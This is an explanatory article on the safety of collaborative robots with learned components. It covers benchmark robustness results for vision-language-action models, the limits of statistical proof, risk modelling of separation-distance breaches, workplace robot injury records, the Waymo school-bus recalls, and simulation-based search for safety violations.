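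In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated these tasks under changed conditions. *MambaAct* (2026) reports results for a newer model, π0.5, on the same benchmark. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera changed | Arm starts in another pose | Light changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
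| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 61.6 | 70.9 | 94.9 | 86.4 |

The newest of the four is clearly more robust, and changed lighting hardly affects it. A changed camera view still lowers its success rate by 35 percentage points. Another recent model, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lost at most 1.6 points when lighting, background or sensor noise changed, but lost 78.8 points when the camera view changed, leaving it with a success rate of 9.8%. It had learned to link places in the image to movements, and when the camera moves, the same object appears in a different place. On a factory floor, a cleaner could cause such a change by bumping into the camera mount.

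Fei and colleagues found that some of the models' robustness was less reassuring than it looked. When they blacked out the main camera completely, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks by relying on the wrist camera. This helps the models finish the task, but a wrist camera shows the object in front of the gripper and may miss an operator approaching from the side. Instructions also had little effect on some models. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the models tended to carry out the original task.

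Real robots show similar weaknesses. In *MambaAct*'s tests on an industrial arm, π0.5 succeeded every time when objects were in positions used in its training. At new positions, its score, which included partial credit for half-finished tasks, fell to 86.5% for pouring nuts and 76.9% for placing tubes. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that a robot placing headphones on a stand succeeded in only 5 of 30 attempts with an unfamiliar camera position. A new training method raised this to 14, and to all 30 on an easier task involving a laptop lid. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation with hardware directly and found strong correlations, which makes the simulated results more credible.

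Most of these studies count only finished tasks, though, and a robot can fail a task without injuring anyone. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted collisions separately. The best model, again π0.5, completed 83 to 89% of simulated tasks that involved interacting with a person, but only 51 to 59% of those where it had to avoid a hand holding an object. In the hardest version of the hand task, it failed in 48.7% of attempts and collided in 10%, so only about a fifth of its failures were collisions. In many of the others, the arm got stuck or hesitated until time ran out.

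Ten collisions in a hundred attempts is still far too many for a robot working beside a person. A conventional motion planner that received every object's exact position from the simulator had no collisions in the same test. This suggests that most of the collisions come from how the model perceives the scene and chooses its path, not from the difficulty of the movement. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation cannot fully reproduce unpredictable human behaviour, which is much of what makes people hard to avoid.

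Some evidence is positive. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps (2025)*, people moved freely around two robots without affecting the performance of the vision-language-action models, as long as they did not cover or interrupt the workspace. However, the test was informal and measured task performance but not how close the robots came to people. The result also does not apply to normal operation of the sorting robot, where the operator reaches into the workspace all day.

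Attackers can deliberately cause failures. Huang and colleagues found that about half or more of their attempts made robot action models break limits on distance, speed or contact. This is little evidence of how often failures happen by accident, but it confirms that a model that performs well on average can still make dangerous movements on some inputs.

### When training changes the system

Retraining a component can remove a known weakness, but it produces a different component. Cui and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds, which set chance steps such as the order of the examples. π0.5's success rate at avoiding a stationary hand averaged 55.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points. A manufacturer that retrains a network on the same data with the same method may therefore get a noticeably better or worse one.

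More data usually help, but average performance can improve while performance in one situation gets worse. When Cui and colleagues increased the demonstrations per task from 50 to 500, collisions in the hardest hand task fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. But after the CORAL robot learned to sort in the dark, it sorted less well with the lights on. If a safety tracker had the same problem, updating it for the night shift could make it less reliable during the day.

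Learning during operation makes this harder to control. A manufacturer that retrains a network in its laboratory can repeat all the tests before releasing it, but nobody repeats them each time the sorting robot's classifier learns from another object. Camilli and colleagues list poor quality from such online training as a risk event separate from insufficient distance.

### Three million hours without a failure

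If proof is out of reach, a manufacturer could try to show by experience that dangerous failures are rare. Performance level d, which ISO 10218 generally required until 2025, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then:

P = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the manufacturer needs a run so long that a system with exactly that rate would get through it without failure only 5% of the time. Setting P to 0.05 and λ to 10⁻⁶ gives:

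T = ln(20)/10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.0 million hours

One robot running day and night would need about 342 years, or about 3 million hours. If a single failure occurs in that time, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Engineers can calculate a relay's failure rate from component data, but they have no comparable data on how often a network will fail to recognise an operator.

A large fleet shortens the wait, since a thousand robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would accumulate three million hours in nine months. But the formula assumes the same failure rate throughout, so the robots would need the same software and similar surroundings. If each robot's classifier learns from a different operator, the classifiers become different systems within weeks. The count also starts again if the manufacturer retrains the network or a factory changes its lighting, because the earlier hours were recorded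 with a different system or under different conditions.

A small software update may leave most of the behaviour unchanged, so a manufacturer could reasonably carry over some of the old evidence instead of restarting from zero, if it can show that the change does not affect detection. For a conventional program, it can often point to the lines it changed. Retraining a network may alter millions of parameters at once, so the manufacturer has to measure the effect of the change instead of deducing it.

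Multiplying small probabilities is also an unreliable way to reach the target, because a detector's misses are not independent from one image to the next. At 30 images per second, a delay of 0.12 seconds corresponds to about four missed images. If a detector missed one image in a thousand purely at random, it would miss four in a row about once in nine million hours of watching a person. In practice, a detector that overlooks an operator in a dark jacket against a dark wall will probably overlook the same operator in the next image, because hardly anything changes in a thirtieth of a second.

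The hours also have to be free of failures, and someone has to be able to confirm that. If a tracker fails to detect the operator while the arm is at the other end of the belt, the failure causes no harm and nobody records it. An independent sensor that checks the tracker would catch some of these failures.

Recordings of dangerous encounters are also rare. Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025), in *LiHRA*, found few data sets of unintended collisions between people and robots, so they staged their own with an actor who pretended not to pay attention. Staged recordings help developers test a monitoring system, but they can't show how often real operators look away.

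### Assuming the worst instead of predicting

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty by ensuring that the arm can stop in time however the person moves, within some physical limit, instead of predicting what the person intends. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate every position the robot and the person could reach, deliberately overestimating both regions. The robot may continue as long as the regions do not overlap. These methods allow it to keep working when a person is only about 0.2 m away.

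Fast reactions make such short distances possible. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the example of a robot that reacts within 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 0.104 = 0.17 m in that time, and the robot's own movement brings the protective separation distance to 0.236 m. The example assumes that the robot brakes from 5 m/s in 50 mm, which looks optimistic because a robot that slows down evenly over 100 milliseconds would cover 250 mm. It also omits uncertainty about the person's position, which can be the largest problem with a learned tracker.

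Worst-case limits work best when protecting a person does not depend on a learned component. A conventional laser scanner stops the arm for anything that enters its field, whether an operator, a visitor or a cardboard box, so it does not have to recognise a person. Limits on the arm's force work without a sensor that detects people. Both methods make the robot slower.

The argument is weaker if people can move faster than the assumed limit. The default of 1.6 m/s is a walking speed, and a running person or a hand thrust forward moves faster. A higher limit solves this, but an integrator has to choose it, and the larger the margin, the less the robot can do near people.

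The guarantee fails altogether if the system does not know that the person is there. The methods that allow a distance of 0.2 m assume that the person's pose is measured continuously, and calculating everywhere the person could be in half a second requires knowing where they are now. If an engineer assumed that the tracker may miss someone at any moment, the robot arm would have to move slowly and gently enough to hit a person without injuring them, and the tracker would add nothing to safety.

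A worst-case limit also does not cover conditions missing from the original analysis. A speed limit calculated for an empty gripper does not cover a long steel part that the factory introduces a year later, or settle whether a pipe in the operator's hands counts as part of the operator. Social rules such as turn-taking are even harder to handle with worst-case assumptions. If an arm always waits in case the operator is about to reach for the next object, the operator will end up sorting everything alone.

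## How an unmet requirement becomes a dangerous situation

The same tracking error can be harmless or can break a finger, depending on where the arm is. To work out which failures matter, Camilli and colleagues model the links between conditions in the workplace and what people want from the robot. They use RiskML, a modelling language that Angelo Susi, a member of the group, published with two others in 2014 to assess the risks of open-source software. They extended it to cover what a learned component perceives.

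### The elements of the risk model

The table describes the elements of the extended model, including the refinements that Adigun and colleagues added. The last column applies these elements to an operator working close to the sorting robot.

| Element | Meaning | Close interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Circumstances in which a risk exists | Operator and arm work close together |
| Indicator | A characteristic of the situation | Person and robot are in the shared space |
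| Domain feature | A measurable property of the surroundings that affects perception | Light level, speed of the person, speed of the arm |
| Event | A change that helps or harms a goal | Insufficient distance |
| Condition | The test for whether the event has occurred | The distance is less than x |
| Likelihood | How probable the event is in this situation | Depends on the speeds and the light |
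| Impact | How strongly the event affects a goal | High |
| Goal | Something a stakeholder wants to achieve or keep | Contact does not happen |

The group added domain features to the language. An event can also be welcome, such as the arm stopping just before a collision.

The condition represents the compliance requirement in the model. Engineers take the condition from a standard, which is much easier when the requirement is a separation distance than when it is an unwritten social rule.

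By ISO's definition, close interaction is already a hazardous situation, but most such situations end without harm. The model is meant to identify what makes injury likely during ordinary shared work.

### When the distance becomes too small

If the operator leans over the belt, the indicator becomes true, so the situation "close interaction" applies. Camilli and colleagues let the person move at up to 2.0 metres per second and the arm at 0.5 to 2.0. The limit x is the current size of the safety zone around the arm, which grows as the arm speeds up. When the distance falls below x, the event "insufficient distance" occurs and the robot has broken the requirement.

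No contact has occurred at this point, and the operator may still step back or the arm may still stop in time. If neither happens, the goal "contact does not happen" fails. That goal supports the goal of a successful collaboration, which in turn supports trust between operator and robot, so a single collision can affect all three.

The likelihood depends on how often each speed occurs. Take an operator who is one metre away and walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. With the braking values that Parma and colleagues used, the arm keeps a sufficient distance only up to 0.565 m/s. If every arm speed in the model's range is equally likely, the likelihood of a breach is:

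(2.0 − 0.565)/(2.0 − 0.5) ≈ 0.96

If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s for 90% of the time and its speed is spread evenly across the whole range for the rest, the likelihood is only about 0.10. An engineer therefore has to measure how the arm moves in practice, because a guess would produce an equally precise figure with little evidence to support it.

Camilli and colleagues treat the impact as high unless the modeller specifies it. This default is cautious, but it gives a fright and a crushed hand the same weight. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* uses a finer scale, rating a harmless contact that startles the operator at 1, a bruise that needs treatment at 4, crushing by the robot at 5 or 6, and fractures higher.

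### Unexpected movement after poor learning

The group's other example begins with the situation "online training", in which the system learns on the job. This exposes the system to the event "poor AI quality", which harms the goal of accurate learning and, through it, the broader goal that the robot respects human needs.

This part of the model does not extend to physical contact, but Adigun and colleagues write that a poorly trained classifier may make the arm move unexpectedly and hit the operator. For example, the operator sees a red object and reaches across the green box, expecting the arm to go to the red one. The classifier has learned the colours badly, so it sends the arm to the green box. The movement and speed are ordinary for the robot, but the operator's forearm is in the way.

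To represent this accident, an engineer would have to connect "poor AI quality" to "insufficient distance". The connection matters much less if a separate safety function slows the arm when a person is near.

A condition for poor learning is also harder to write than one for distance. An engineer might set a minimum accuracy over the last fifty objects, but measuring it requires somebody to know the right box for each object. The robot would count a confident mistake as a success unless the operator noticed and corrected it.

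### A faster conveyor belt

Adigun and colleagues also produced a failure in simulation that did not start with bad learning or a broken part. The simulated cell contained an arm with a gripper, a conveyor belt carrying objects, an operator and a camera. A neural network trained to detect the objects and the operator's hands received the camera's images. The simulator drew the safety zone as a circle around the arm.

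With the belt at 0.1 metres per second, the collaboration was safe. Their search for violations then raised the speed to 0.5, with several effects:

1. The objects arrived faster, so the arm moved faster too.
2. A faster arm needs more room to stop, so the safety zone grew.
3. The arm and the objects got out of step, and the last object fell off the end of the belt.
4. The operator's left hand was very close to the arm, inside the larger zone and partly hidden from the camera.

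Adigun and colleagues do not give the arm's speed, but the distance formula shows how much a safety zone can grow when an arm speeds up. With Parma and colleagues' values, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s must keep 0.94 m away from a person walking towards it, and at 1.0 m/s it must keep 1.48 m away. An operator who stays 1.2 m from the arm would therefore be far enough away at the lower speed but too close at the higher one.

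The requirement failed because the belt's speed changed the arm's speed, which changed the distance the operator had to keep, and nobody had told the operator. This could happen without any part breaking. The belt ran at its set speed, the arm adjusted to keep up, and the camera recorded what was in front of it, so an engineer who tested each part separately could have passed all of them.

The hidden hand makes the breach more dangerous, but Adigun and colleagues do not report whether the network missed the hand, or how much the larger zone and the blocked view each contributed. They report a breach of the safety zone, not a collision. The simulation is good evidence that such a combination is possible, but it does not show how often one occurs in a factory.

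A supervisor would probably notice the fallen object before noticing that the arm was too close to anyone, and might ask the operator to catch the next one. That would put the operator's hand even nearer to the arm.

### Four possible outcomes

A breach and an injury are separate facts, so shared work can end in four ways.

| | Nobody gets hurt | Somebody gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements met** | The arm slows down and the operator takes a part | The arm stops correctly, and the operator cuts a finger on the part it holds |
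| **Requirement broken** | The arm comes too close, but the operator steps back | The arm comes too close and strikes the operator |

Compliant, harmless work is by far the most common outcome, but it is weak evidence of safety. One would expect a year without injuries whether the limit is well chosen, the limit is far stricter than necessary, or the robot has a rare failure that has not happened yet.

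When a breach causes no harm, the reason is often luck. Counting such breaches does not measure danger, but if someone records them, they are the most useful outcome for prevention because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm.

When a system breaches a requirement and an operator is injured, investigators still have to show that the breach caused the injury. If the breach was a missing CE marking, for example, the marking itself would not have prevented an injury to the operator's wrist.

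The cut finger shows that someone can get hurt even though the arm stayed within every limit on distance, speed and force. Since the workpiece is part of the application, the integrator should have considered its sharp edge and perhaps required gloves. If the integrator overlooked the edge, the application only appeared to comply; otherwise, the cut is part of the residual risk.

To illustrate how far compliance can indicate safety, suppose the operator reaches towards the arm 10,000 times and the arm breaks its distance limit on 100 of them.

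| | Reaches | Injuries | Injuries per 10,000 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance limit met | 9,900 | 1 | about 1 |
| Distance limit broken | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Reaching during a breach is about a hundred times as dangerous as reaching at any other time, so a breach is an excellent warning sign. But preventing every breach would avoid only one of the two injuries. Someone who saw only the two accident reports, one from each row, might conclude that the distance limit makes no difference.

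### What the injury records contain

Real accident records have this weakness because they cover only cases in which somebody got hurt. Several researchers have tried to identify robot accidents in them. Layne searched a national census of deaths at work for words such as "robot" and "cobot" (*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, 2023). Sanders, Şener and Chen used American employers' severe-injury reports to OSHA (*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, 2024). Suresh, Konda and colleagues reviewed insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries (*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, 2026). *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* adds figures for South Korea.

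| Records | Period | Cases | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, United States | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 stationary, 7 mobile |
| Severe injuries, United States | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | 54 stationary, 23 mobile |
| Compensation claims, Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 fixed, 64 mobile, 75 unclear |
| Accidents, South Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | 355 of the cases in manufacturing |

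At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance, so the people who died were mostly not collaborating with the robot in any ordinary sense. Where the description includes the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In 32 cases, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact. Layne concludes that most of the deaths appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, and recommends keeping people out of the guarded area and cutting the power completely before maintenance.

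The severe injuries more closely resemble the dangers of a shared workspace. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for collision-avoidance systems that detect individual limbs. A system that detects only whether a person is nearby would not stop a gripper from closing on a finger. Amputations may be overrepresented because employers must report every one but can leave out many other injuries.

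Many of the Ohio claims had little to do with a robot's movement. Overexertion, such as lifting parts of a robot or loading workpieces, accounted for 222 claims, and falls, slips and trips for another 114. Together they make up 31% of the total. Falls cost an average of $21,498 per claim, almost three times the overall average. In 202 claims, the robot had no power. Better limits on distance and force would have prevented few of these injuries, though the employer may have broken other rules on lifting or keeping floors tidy.

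### Collaborative applications and learned components

Suresh and colleagues classified 815 of the Ohio claims, or 75.7%, as collaborative, but this category probably includes many workers who loaded or tended an ordinary industrial robot. The figure therefore may not mean that collaborative applications cause most robot injuries. The reviewers had to judge from descriptions of one to three sentences, and they counted tasks such as welding, assembly and material handling as collaborative. The claims also go back to 2001, fifteen years before ISO published its detailed guidance on collaborative robots.

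Layne does not count collaborative robots separately. Neither his study nor the Ohio one records whether a robot had learned components, so they cannot show how many people these components have injured. The number may well be small, since much of the data comes from years when few factory robots had any. But if a robot hit someone's hand because a tracker failed to detect it, the accident would probably appear in these records as "struck by robot arm", like any other.

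The trends are also hard to interpret. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over twenty years while factories installed more robots. Suresh and colleagues suggest that newer safety standards may have helped, which is plausible. But they had no reliable employee counts to calculate injury rates, and their data leave out many very large employers, which insure themselves. Layne found no similar fall in deaths, with 19 in the first thirteen years of his study period and 22 in the last thirteen.

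All these counts are probably too low, because a keyword search finds an accident only if the record contains one of the keywords, and workers do not claim for every injury. Claims Journal (2019) quotes NIOSH, the American research institute for workplace safety, as saying that robot injuries lack standard classification codes. Layne reports that officials were considering such codes. A code for "robot" would help with counting, but investigators would also need to record the software version, what the sensors detected and which requirement the robot had not met.

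The records therefore support only part of Camilli and colleagues' argument. Robots injure and kill people, often after someone enters a space while the machine still has power. It is not known whether unmet requirements in learning robots have added to these injuries.

### A death in a die-casting plant

In 1984, a 34-year-old American was operating an automated die-casting system in which a hydraulic robot moved hot-formed metal parts from one machine to another for trimming. He had 15 years of experience in die-casting and had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*. His death was the first robot-related fatality that NIOSH investigated under its programme on workplace deaths.

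A safety rail with an interlocked entrance surrounded the robot. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how the operator crossed the rail instead of using the entrance, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor. Layne notes that he had not shut down the power or locked the system out. The robot kept working, and its rear end swung round and pinned him against a steel safety pole, though its arm did not hit him.

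The risk model describes the accident fairly well. The situation was a person within reach of a powered robot, and a suitable condition would have been "anyone inside the rail while the power is on". The interlock was supposed to prevent this, but it covered only people who used the entrance. The operator crossed the rail instead, and nothing in the system detected him.

The death is harder to assign to one of the four outcomes. If the requirement concerns only how the robot moves, the robot may have complied, since it carried out its program. If the requirement covers the whole installation, a rail that a worker can cross in a moment looks inadequate. Designers now have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a worker taking a short cut to pick up scrap.

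The pole made the accident worse because it trapped the man between a moving part and a fixed one. ISO sets its strictest contact limits for this kind of trapping. Posch thinks the man may have believed the robot's rear was safe. A rule that measures distance only from the tip of the arm is based on a similar assumption.

A maintenance worker in Japan had died in a similar way three years earlier. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but he climbed over it. According to Posch, the worker's colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off and could not help him. A learned tracker might have saved either man by stopping the robot however he entered, if the tracker covered the back of the machine as well as the gripper.

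### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Factories rarely disclose breaches that hurt nobody. Breaches on the road are better documented because regulators, schools and bystanders can all observe a car. Waymo's driverless taxis provide a detailed example.

American states broadly require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, and to stay stopped until the lights go off. In Atlanta, a Waymo taxi with no safety operator on board drove around the front of such a bus, close to students who were getting off, and then along the whole left side, past the stop sign that extends from the bus on an arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. In its opening document, NHTSA (2025) considered earlier similar incidents very likely because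 Waymo's taxis were driving about two million miles a week.

More cases soon emerged in Austin, Texas. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents that the city's school district had documented as violations of state and city law. The district had asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while children travel to and from school. Topka asked whether Waymo had done so and whether it had developed a software fix.

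Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), taxis that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The report links this to features designed to keep the taxis from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

This explanation suggests that the taxis recognised the bus but responded wrongly, a problem that a better camera would not have solved. Keeping out of a bus's way is considerate and usually right, but it conflicts with the law when the bus is letting children off, much as ALMI's rule for a fall conflicted with its rule for a fire.

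The software fix did not end the breaches. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the fix was fully deployed on 17 November 2025, before Waymo filed the recall. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that the Austin district had counted a twentieth incident by 5 December, and that a spokesman said the citation came after Waymo had declared the problem fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, is examining further incidents that occurred in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

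Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so these were breaches without harm. In one of the Austin incidents, though, a taxi drove past while a student was still in the road. The twenty violations should be compared with the number of stopped school buses the taxis met, not with the two million miles a week that may make them look rare.

An injury alone does not show that a system breached a requirement. In a separate accident on 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA (2026) opened another investigation. Until NHTSA establishes how the taxi behaved, the injury could have resulted from a breach or occurred even though the taxi complied.

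In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a manufacturer's fix worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and the regulator said that most of the incidents had occurred after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but school buses run much less during the summer holidays, and violations are cited only if somebody records them. NHTSA still has to find out why the taxis kept passing school buses after the fix.

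## Searching for violations before use

Schools and regulators found Waymo's violations after its taxis had driven past stopped buses on public roads. A robot manufacturer can look for violations earlier, in a simulation where the arm can't hurt anyone. But even a simple robot cell allows far more situations than a computer can simulate, and most of them are harmless. Researchers therefore search for the dangerous cases with an optimiser, a program that chooses each new simulation based on the results of the previous ones.

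### From a situation to a lighting rule

Adigun and colleagues describe such a search for a robot arm whose camera feeds a neural network. It is the procedure that uncovered the failure at the faster conveyor belt. Applied to the sorting robot, it has these steps:

1. An engineer chooses a situation from the risk model, such as the operator's hands above the belt, and the condition that counts as a violation.
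2. The engineer gives each domain feature a range, for example 50 to 2,000 lux for the light and 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second for the belt.
3. The simulator builds a scene from one value of each feature. The network processes the simulated camera image, the controller moves the arm, and the cycle repeats until the run ends.
4. The program measures how close the run came to a violation.
5. The optimiser uses this measurement to choose the next values, until the time for simulations runs out.
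6. The program labels every run as compliant or non-compliant.
7. A decision tree finds the feature values that separate the two groups.
8. The engineer changes the workplace or the training data and starts the search again.

The fourth step needs a number, because a plain pass or fail doesn't tell the optimiser whether it is getting closer to a violation. For a distance requirement, a suitable number is the smallest margin during the run:

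m = min over t of [d(t) − S_p(t)]

Here d(t) is the distance between person and robot at time t, and S_p(t) is the protective separation distance. A negative m means a violation. With the braking values that Parma and colleagues used, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s has to stay at least 1.48 m from an approaching person. In a run where the person gets as close as 1.9 m, the margin is 0.42 m, and in one where they reach 1.6 m, it is 0.12 m. Both runs comply, but the second is a better starting point for the next attempt because it is closer to a violation.

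Adigun and colleagues give distance as an example of what to minimise, but this can mislead the search because compliance also depends on speed. An arm moving at 0.1 m/s complies at 0.6 m, while an arm moving at 1.0 m/s violates the limit at 1.4 m. A search that minimises distance would treat the first run as more dangerous.

The decision tree splits the runs by one feature at a time. A common method chooses the threshold that best separates compliant from non-compliant runs. It measures how mixed each resulting group is with the Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of non-compliant runs in the group. The impurity is 0 if all runs have the same label and 0.5 if half are non-compliant.

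Suppose 50 of 200 runs violated the distance limit, which gives an impurity of 0.375. The light was below 100 lux in 40 runs, and 38 of those were violations, so the 160 brighter runs contain the other 12. Splitting at 100 lux produces groups with impurities of 0.095 and 0.139, a size-weighted average of 0.13. If no other threshold gives a lower average, the tree splits there first.

The example tree published by Adigun and colleagues splits first at 100 lux. Below that level, non-compliance is almost certain. Above it, certain combinations of other features still make a violation more likely. Adigun and colleagues suggest that engineers can install enough lighting to rule out the dark cases and, for the brighter ones, retrain the network on simulated scenes with those combinations of features.

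Where better lighting solves the problem, it is a better remedy than retraining the network, because anyone can check it with a light meter, whereas engineers have to test a retrained network again. A dim corridor is lit to about 100 lux, so most factories would already meet the rule unless a lamp failed.

The optimiser is designed to search for failures, so the tree's percentages are not probabilities for the factory. In the invented example, violations in light below 100 lux make up 19% of all runs. If the real cell is that dark for only 1% of working time, these violations would affect just under 1% of working time. Adigun and colleagues want to feed the tree's likelihoods back into the risk model, but an engineer should first weight them by how often each condition occurs in the factory.

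### The same detector score, very different robots

Offline testing is much simpler than online testing. An engineer gives the network stored images and compares its answers with the correct ones. Online testing runs the whole robot in a loop with its surroundings, as in the procedure above. Adigun and colleagues cite Fitash Ul Haq and others' 2020 comparison of the two methods on a self-driving car as evidence that offline testing finds fewer safety violations.

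*In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk and Reid, 2024) gives figures showing how large the difference can be for robot arms. In the simulation, an arm picks three cardboard boxes off a conveyor and places them on a pallet, guided by a network that estimates each box's centre and angle from an overhead image. One version of the robot has a suction gripper, and the other has a parallel gripper, which closes two fingers around smaller boxes.

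They trained a network for each version on 960 synthetic images and tested it offline on another 240. Both networks scored 0.98 out of 1 on mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it outlines them. The same networks then guided the simulated arms through random scenes. A test failed if, for example, a box ended up more than 5 degrees crooked or more than half its size away from the target.

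| | Suction gripper | Parallel gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Offline score (mAP) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Random scenes | 1,093 | 1,100 |
| Failed tests | 532 (49%) | 27 (2.5%) |
| Failures despite an acceptable prediction | 22 | 18 |

Robots using two networks with the same offline score therefore had failure rates that differed by a factor of twenty. An average over many images is a poor guide to whether an error of a few degrees matters for a particular gripper. Errors also accumulate over a task. If each box fails independently, a 20% failure rate per box spoils about half of all three-box tests.

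The online tests were slightly harder than the offline ones because boxes could be rotated by up to 30 degrees instead of 25. If the angles were evenly spread, about 42% of the random scenes contained at least one box rotated beyond the training range. But the parallel gripper was tested at the same angles and rarely failed, so the wider range cannot be the whole explanation.

Offline testing cannot find the failures in the last row, because the network's output was acceptable in each of them. For instance, the open parallel gripper could bump into a neighbouring box. The equivalent for a collaborative robot would be a controller that reacts too late even though the tracker locates the operator's hand correctly.

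Offline tests are still worth doing because they take little computing time. Each online test took about five minutes on a cloud computer with a graphics processor, so a search of 220 tests took 17 to 19 hours. A manufacturer can use stored images to discard poor networks, then test only the promising ones in the simulator.

### Optimised search against random search

MARTENS, the testing program that Humeniuk and Reid used, also includes a genetic algorithm. It keeps the scenes in which the network made the largest errors, recombines their box positions and light levels, and adds small random changes. In about the same number of tests as random search, it found 49% more failures with the suction gripper, 794 in total. With the parallel gripper, it found 34 failures instead of 27, or 26% more.

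The first difference is far too large to be due to chance. The second could be, because two equally good searches that found 61 failures between them would typically differ by about eight. The algorithm also found only 12 suction-gripper failures with an acceptable prediction, compared with 22 for random search. Its score rewarded errors by the network, so it was not steered towards faults elsewhere.

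These simulations contained boxes but no people. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, placed a virtual worker in a robot cell with conventional safety devices (fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain). The worker could combine five ways of walking or turning with six postures, giving 30 possible actions. There are 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possible sequences of eight actions, and each search could try only 200 of them.

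The experiment planted one safety flaw at a time and compared random behaviour with two versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds sequences step by step and returns more often to beginnings that have led to high rewards. The reward rose when the worker was close to a fast-moving robot. Each method had ten attempts at each flaw.

| Planted flaw | Random search | Tree search, two versions |
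|---|---|---|
| Scanner field too narrow | 3 of 10 | 10 and 10 of 10 |
| Robot's elbow reaches into the maintenance bay | 3 of 10 | 8 and 9 of 10 |
| Part of the fence missing | 8 of 10 | 10 and 10 of 10 |

The advantage is clear, although the researchers helped all the methods by starting the worker in a sensible place.

In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021), the same three researchers simulated mistakes in a real workflow, in which a worker fetches a part, waits for a driverless vehicle to pass, and puts the part down in front of a robot arm. Choosing one of four actions at each of six steps gives 4,096 sequences, but only 266 are physically possible, since nobody can put down a part before picking it up. The program simulated the sequences closest to the correct one first, counting each added, skipped, replaced or swapped step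 as one error. It then varied the worker's walking speed and the spot where the worker put the part down, to make the riskiest sequences more dangerous.

With 500 simulations, this search found an average of 34 hazardous orders, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300, it found 16.9, slightly fewer than random search's 17.2. This is probably because 500 simulations were enough to try all 266 orders once and use the other 234 runs on the riskiest ones, while the 300-simulation search tried only 180 orders and had 120 runs left. A variant that picked orders randomly, with a higher probability for riskier ones, did worse than random search with either number of simulations. An integrator who buys a search program should therefore ask how it compares with random testing on a similar cell.

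### Many failures or many kinds of failure

The researchers had designed the cell so that the arm and the vehicle could each hit the worker, and many different mistakes led to the same collisions. The 34 hazardous orders therefore came from fewer than 34 separate flaws, and fixing one might remove twenty of the failures at once.

In *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*, Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023) examined this problem on a collaborative robot with learned components. They clustered similar hazardous runs and ranked search algorithms by how varied their failures were. They concluded that choosing an algorithm by the number of failures alone may be misleading. Their replication package contains results for four algorithms, one of them apparently random search, and sorts the runs into failures, passes and false "positives".

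A test of a mobile factory robot supports this conclusion. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, connected the robot's actual control software to a simulator. They trained a virtual pedestrian to cause collisions, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The better of two versions caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons. But it found only slightly more kinds of collision, 62 of the 78 to be found across nine test settings, compared with 59 for random walking.

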